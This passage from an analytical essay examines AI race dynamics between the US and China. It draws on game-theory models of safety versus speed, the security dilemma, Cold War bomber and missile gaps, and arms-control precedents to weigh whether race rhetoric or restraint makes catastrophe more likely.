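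A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to choose one level of safety for every situation. Cutting safety would win it a few more races, but would also add danger to the races it was going to win anyway. When capabilities are public, the leader can work out the highest safety level it can choose without losing its lead, which is its margin over the runner-up divided by the enmity between them. If the margin is 0.1 and the enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster.

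Extra competitors increase the danger in most versions of the model. When no team knows any capabilities, including its own, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60 percent. Armstrong and colleagues also find that when enmity is low and taking risks matters more than skill, making everyone's capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own, though it is always safest if no team knows any capabilities.

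No government could create that kind of ignorance about AI, since companies publish test scores with each new model. The useful lesson is that a narrow lead can make the leader less careful. Reports that China has almost caught up could therefore lead American companies to take more risks, whether or not the reports are right.

The result about information also depends on the teams choosing their safety once and never responding to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Danger begins when the more capable company gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Both companies race if the danger is low and pace themselves if it is high. In between, either pattern can sustain itself, as in a stag hunt.

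Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. A company that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain from breaking an agreement. This is compatible with the earlier paper, where companies have a reason to hurry if they learn that a rival is close behind. Here, the useful information is whether the rival has slowed down, and being able to see that gives a company a reason to trust it. Ideally, inspectors would check a rival's conduct without learning exactly how good its models are, but in practice they would probably learn something about both.

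*Racing to Ruin* adds trust, meaning a company's belief that its rival is rational and not a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, both companies race until disaster. When it is high, two rational companies almost always stop. When it is moderate, they might do either, and more openness can at first make stopping less likely, because a company that knows it will soon see whether its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to go first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes safe again.

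People behave somewhat like this in experiments too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. Participants' attitudes to risk, early habits and fear of falling behind helped to explain their unsafe choices, as did their opponents' behaviour. The participants played for themselves and put only themselves at risk. A government would have advisers and intelligence reports, and would endanger its own citizens and everyone else.

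### The security dilemma

Each country has to guess from what it can observe whether the other will race, and much of that evidence is ambiguous. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the resulting problem, the security dilemma, in a classic 1978 paper. One country arms itself because it is afraid. Its neighbour can't tell whether it is acting from fear or ambition, so the neighbour arms too, and the first country takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid. Both end up poorer and less safe, although neither wanted to attack.

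The problem is worst when the same equipment is useful for attack and defence, as with tanks or AI. A model that finds flaws in a power company's software could help engineers repair them or help a foreign army cause a blackout. A data centre that trains models for hospitals can also train them for the navy. The US may see its restrictions on chip sales as a defensive way to protect its lead, while Chinese officials see an attempt to keep their country weak.

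Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of an AI race between the US and China: the US could lose, the race could lead to war, or people could lose control of AI. In the model above, a country that loses the race gets V, while a nuclear war or a loss of control would give both countries 0. A country that races to avoid losing makes war and loss of control more likely.

They expect a race to make war more likely by speeding up military decisions and making it harder to judge who is stronger. A weaker nuclear power might let machines decide when to launch, as the Soviet Union partly did with a system nicknamed "Dead Hand". A country might also attack before its rival's AI became unbeatable. They give two reasons to doubt this last possibility: leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking the data centres of a nuclear power would be extremely risky. But those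 leaders might change their minds if they saw an intelligence explosion beginning in the other country.

The security dilemma doesn't explain every conflict. If one country wants to dominate another, the threatened country is right to arm, and reassurance will only help the aggressor. Supporters of the race argument generally think China does want to dominate. China's published plans do not show that it wants to use superintelligence for world domination, but they can't rule this out, and a careful government would not rely on them alone.

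### How talk of a race can fulfil itself

In the model's stag hunt, if each country thinks the other is 30 percent likely to race, caution is worth 0.575 and racing 0.557, so both are cautious. Officials in one country then announce that a race is under way and that they intend to win it. The rival now thinks that country is 50 percent likely to race, which makes racing slightly better than caution, at 0.518 against 0.515. The rival speeds up, and the officials feel vindicated when they see it.

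At 50 percent, the rival gains almost nothing by racing. But once both countries race, each gets 0.42 instead of 0.665. A race is also harder to stop than to start, because a country that has watched its rival race for a year may put the chance that the rival will continue at 90 percent, and will need a lot of reassurance before it lowers that estimate below 47 percent.

Talk can also change what the countries think is at stake. The claim "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" implies that V is close to zero. Someone who believes this will race when they would otherwise have been cautious, whatever they expect the rival to do.

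*Against racing to AGI* describes how one country's racing can persuade another to join in, by making the other country fear being dominated and by making an agreement look hopeless. Werner similarly argued in 2024 that presenting AI as a contest of "us versus them" gives China an incentive to race.

Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarises a collection of essays on the same theme from the AI & Geopolitics Project at the University of Cambridge. Verity Harding, who directs the project and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, calls the idea of a US-China arms race "a self-fulfilling prophecy that fosters nationalism". She argues that countries are left with one rule, "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up", because nobody knows where the finish line is.

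Harding would rather politicians learned from the space race, in which diplomacy helped to create common rules. The US and the Soviet Union agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, while both were still trying to reach the Moon. This shows that countries can make agreements while they compete. But nuclear weapons in orbit had few military advantages over missiles on the ground, so the two countries gave up little, whereas the US and China would give up much more by limiting frontier AI.

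In another essay, the economist Diane Coyle thinks the arms race metaphor harms middle-sized powers because it suggests that they can only choose a side. Martha Lane Fox points to aviation, which became safe because the industry came to treat safety as a shared responsibility. Airlines compete fiercely for passengers, so her example is good evidence that competition need not ruin safety. It may apply less well to AI, though, because no airline expects to dominate the others permanently by launching one aircraft first.

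### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The US has twice reacted strongly to a Soviet lead that did not exist. In July 1955, American observers at a Moscow air show counted 28 new long-range bombers, far more than they expected. The Soviet air force had apparently flown some of the aircraft past them twice. American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of these bombers by the end of the decade, and in 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower requested.

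American spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union that year and found few of the bombers. By 1960 the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers, while the US had more than 500 B-52s.

By then Americans were worried about missiles instead. After the launch of Sputnik in 1957, intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after seeing pictures from the first spy satellites, analysts reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The US already had more missiles than that, but Kennedy's government went on to plan for 1,000 of a new type, the Minuteman.

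Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later accepted much of the argument that belief in a race had helped cause one. In a 1967 speech he said that with better information about Soviet plans, the US would not have needed to build such a large arsenal. He described an "action-reaction" process in which each side's weapons prompted the other to build more. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, and then built intercontinental missiles so quickly that it had more than the US by about 1970.

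This history is good evidence that false beliefs about a rival can cause a country to arm, but weaker evidence about how the rival responds. Soviet leaders had other reasons to build missiles, including their humiliation over Cuba and the influence of their own arms industry. Nikita Khrushchev had also encouraged American fears by boasting about missiles he did not have.

American intelligence sometimes made the opposite mistake. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in the 1970s that analysts had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build during the 1960s. Someone who simply distrusted warnings about Soviet missiles would have been wrong for most of that decade.

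The missile gap is a better comparison for judging China's intentions in AI than for judging its abilities. The US can test Chinese models, which really are only months behind. But officials can't check a government's aims with satellite photographs, so a mistake about whether China is trying to dominate the world through AI could last much longer than belief in the missile gap did.

### Have American words changed what China does?

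If talk of a race causes one, Chinese policy should have shifted toward racing after prominent American statements. The congressional commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in November 2024 is a useful test because it was public and explicitly about AGI. Neither China's AI+ policy, published nine months later, nor its five-year plan of March 2026 called for a race to AGI. China could have responded in secret, but its published priorities show little sign of change.

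The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that some Chinese leaders felt insulted by Howard Lutnick's talk of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and that regulators responded by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip. If so, an American official's words changed Chinese policy within weeks. But the change pushed China towards making its own chips and left its developers with less computing power in the meantime, which would slow any race to AGI.

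American talk of a race may also weaken people in China who favour caution. One participant at the 2025 conference in Shanghai said the first line of Trump's AI Action Plan had this effect. The theory predicts this, but the evidence is one person's account, and nobody has shown that such talk caused a particular Chinese safety rule to fail.

There is better evidence that China's stated ambitions helped persuade the United States to compete harder. After Eric Schmidt and others presented China's 2017 AI plan as a challenge, Congress created a commission on AI that helped shape American policy.

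Chinese companies' recent interest in self-improving AI is hard to attribute to American speeches. The companies could see AI becoming much more useful for research in 2026, and would probably have wanted to use it that way whatever American politicians said. Rendall and colleagues, who strongly criticise talk of a race, did not claim in October 2026 that such talk had already drawn China into one. They wrote about what would happen "should it goad Beijing into a contest".

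Belief in a race could plausibly cause one, but there is little evidence that American words have made China race. American actions probably matter more, because Chinese officials can't ignore a rule that stops their companies from buying chips the way they can ignore a slogan.

### When restraint invites a rival to advance

Opponents of restraint can also cite the Cold War. The US stopped adding intercontinental missiles in 1967, when it had 1,054, but the Soviet Union continued until it had about 1,600. In 1979 Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, told Congress, "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." The American restraint was only partial, because from 1970 the US put several warheads on many of its missiles. Still, the American limit did not persuade Soviet leaders to stop at the same number.

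Applied to AI, the objection is that a slowdown would show China it had a chance to overtake. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a moratorium by the US alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It was responding to an October 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely.

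*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the think tank cited Alibaba's plan to pursue superintelligence and spend $53 billion. The paper places this announcement shortly after the statement, but Alibaba had made both the goal and the spending public before it. The example is relevant to whether China would join a ban, but it can't show that Western calls for restraint encouraged the company.

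Roussel and colleagues make the objection more exact with a model of two countries, one ahead of the other, that each choose to race or pause. When the countries are nearly level, they tend to race. When the leader is well ahead and fears a catastrophe, it may pause while the follower sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing, an outcome they call "Subversion". Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium could serve both countries' interests if leaders feared a loss of control enough, but admit that the room for one currently seems limited.

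Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper as well as *Against racing to AGI* and the article on the three dangers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of his co-authors on this paper work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

Restraint is less likely to let a rival pull ahead when the cautious country starts with a large lead. Suppose the two-country model is changed so that America has a 60 percent chance of leading if only China races, and an 80 percent chance if both race or neither does. With V = 0.4 and the higher risks, America gets 0.532 if it is cautious while China races and 0.528 if both race. A country with a large enough lead can therefore be right to go slowly even if it is sure its rival will race.

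China's best response to a cautious America then depends on how much it fears an American lead. If China values an American lead at 0.4, it does better by being cautious too (0.494 against 0.448 for racing), but if it thinks that lead would be as bad as a catastrophe, it does better by racing (0.28 against 0.19 for caution). China is therefore more likely to match American restraint if it thinks it could accept coming second. Promises of "global dominance" make that harder for China to believe, even if America slows down.

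A follower can sometimes advance without ruining the arrangement. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, the trailing company races until it catches up, while the leader waits for safety research, and then the two keep pace with each other. The leader accepts this because going further alone would be too dangerous. That may suit a company that cares only about profit, but many Americans would object on political grounds to letting China catch up, and a policy of pacing would have to survive their objections.

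Other steps would reassure China while preserving America's lead. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on how to keep AI under control, as the US shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But some of this research also makes models more useful, so officials would have to decide case by case what they could share safely.

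A country could also threaten to respond if its rival raced. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that countries should deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but are unsure whether it is wise. If cyberattacks failed, a government would have to choose between bombing a data centre and abandoning its threat. It might also attack by mistake, because AI progress is hard to observe from outside.

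Restraint in nuclear testing has both failed and succeeded. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but in September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly began a large series of tests. The US could detect them and resumed its own tests within two weeks, so it lost little by waiting. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the US would stop testing in the atmosphere as long as others did. The Soviet Union agreed to a treaty less than two months later.

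Biological weapons show what can happen when countries can't check on each other. Abraham and colleagues cite the 1972 convention banning them as a case of rivals agreeing to restraint. But the convention had no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Some of the scientists involved later said they had believed the Americans were cheating too.

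AI falls between these two cases. A country would struggle to hide the huge data centres that train frontier models, but inspectors could not easily tell from outside what the chips were doing, or notice a new method that needed far fewer of them. The US could therefore detect some kinds of Chinese cheating in time to speed up again, but might miss others until China had taken the lead.
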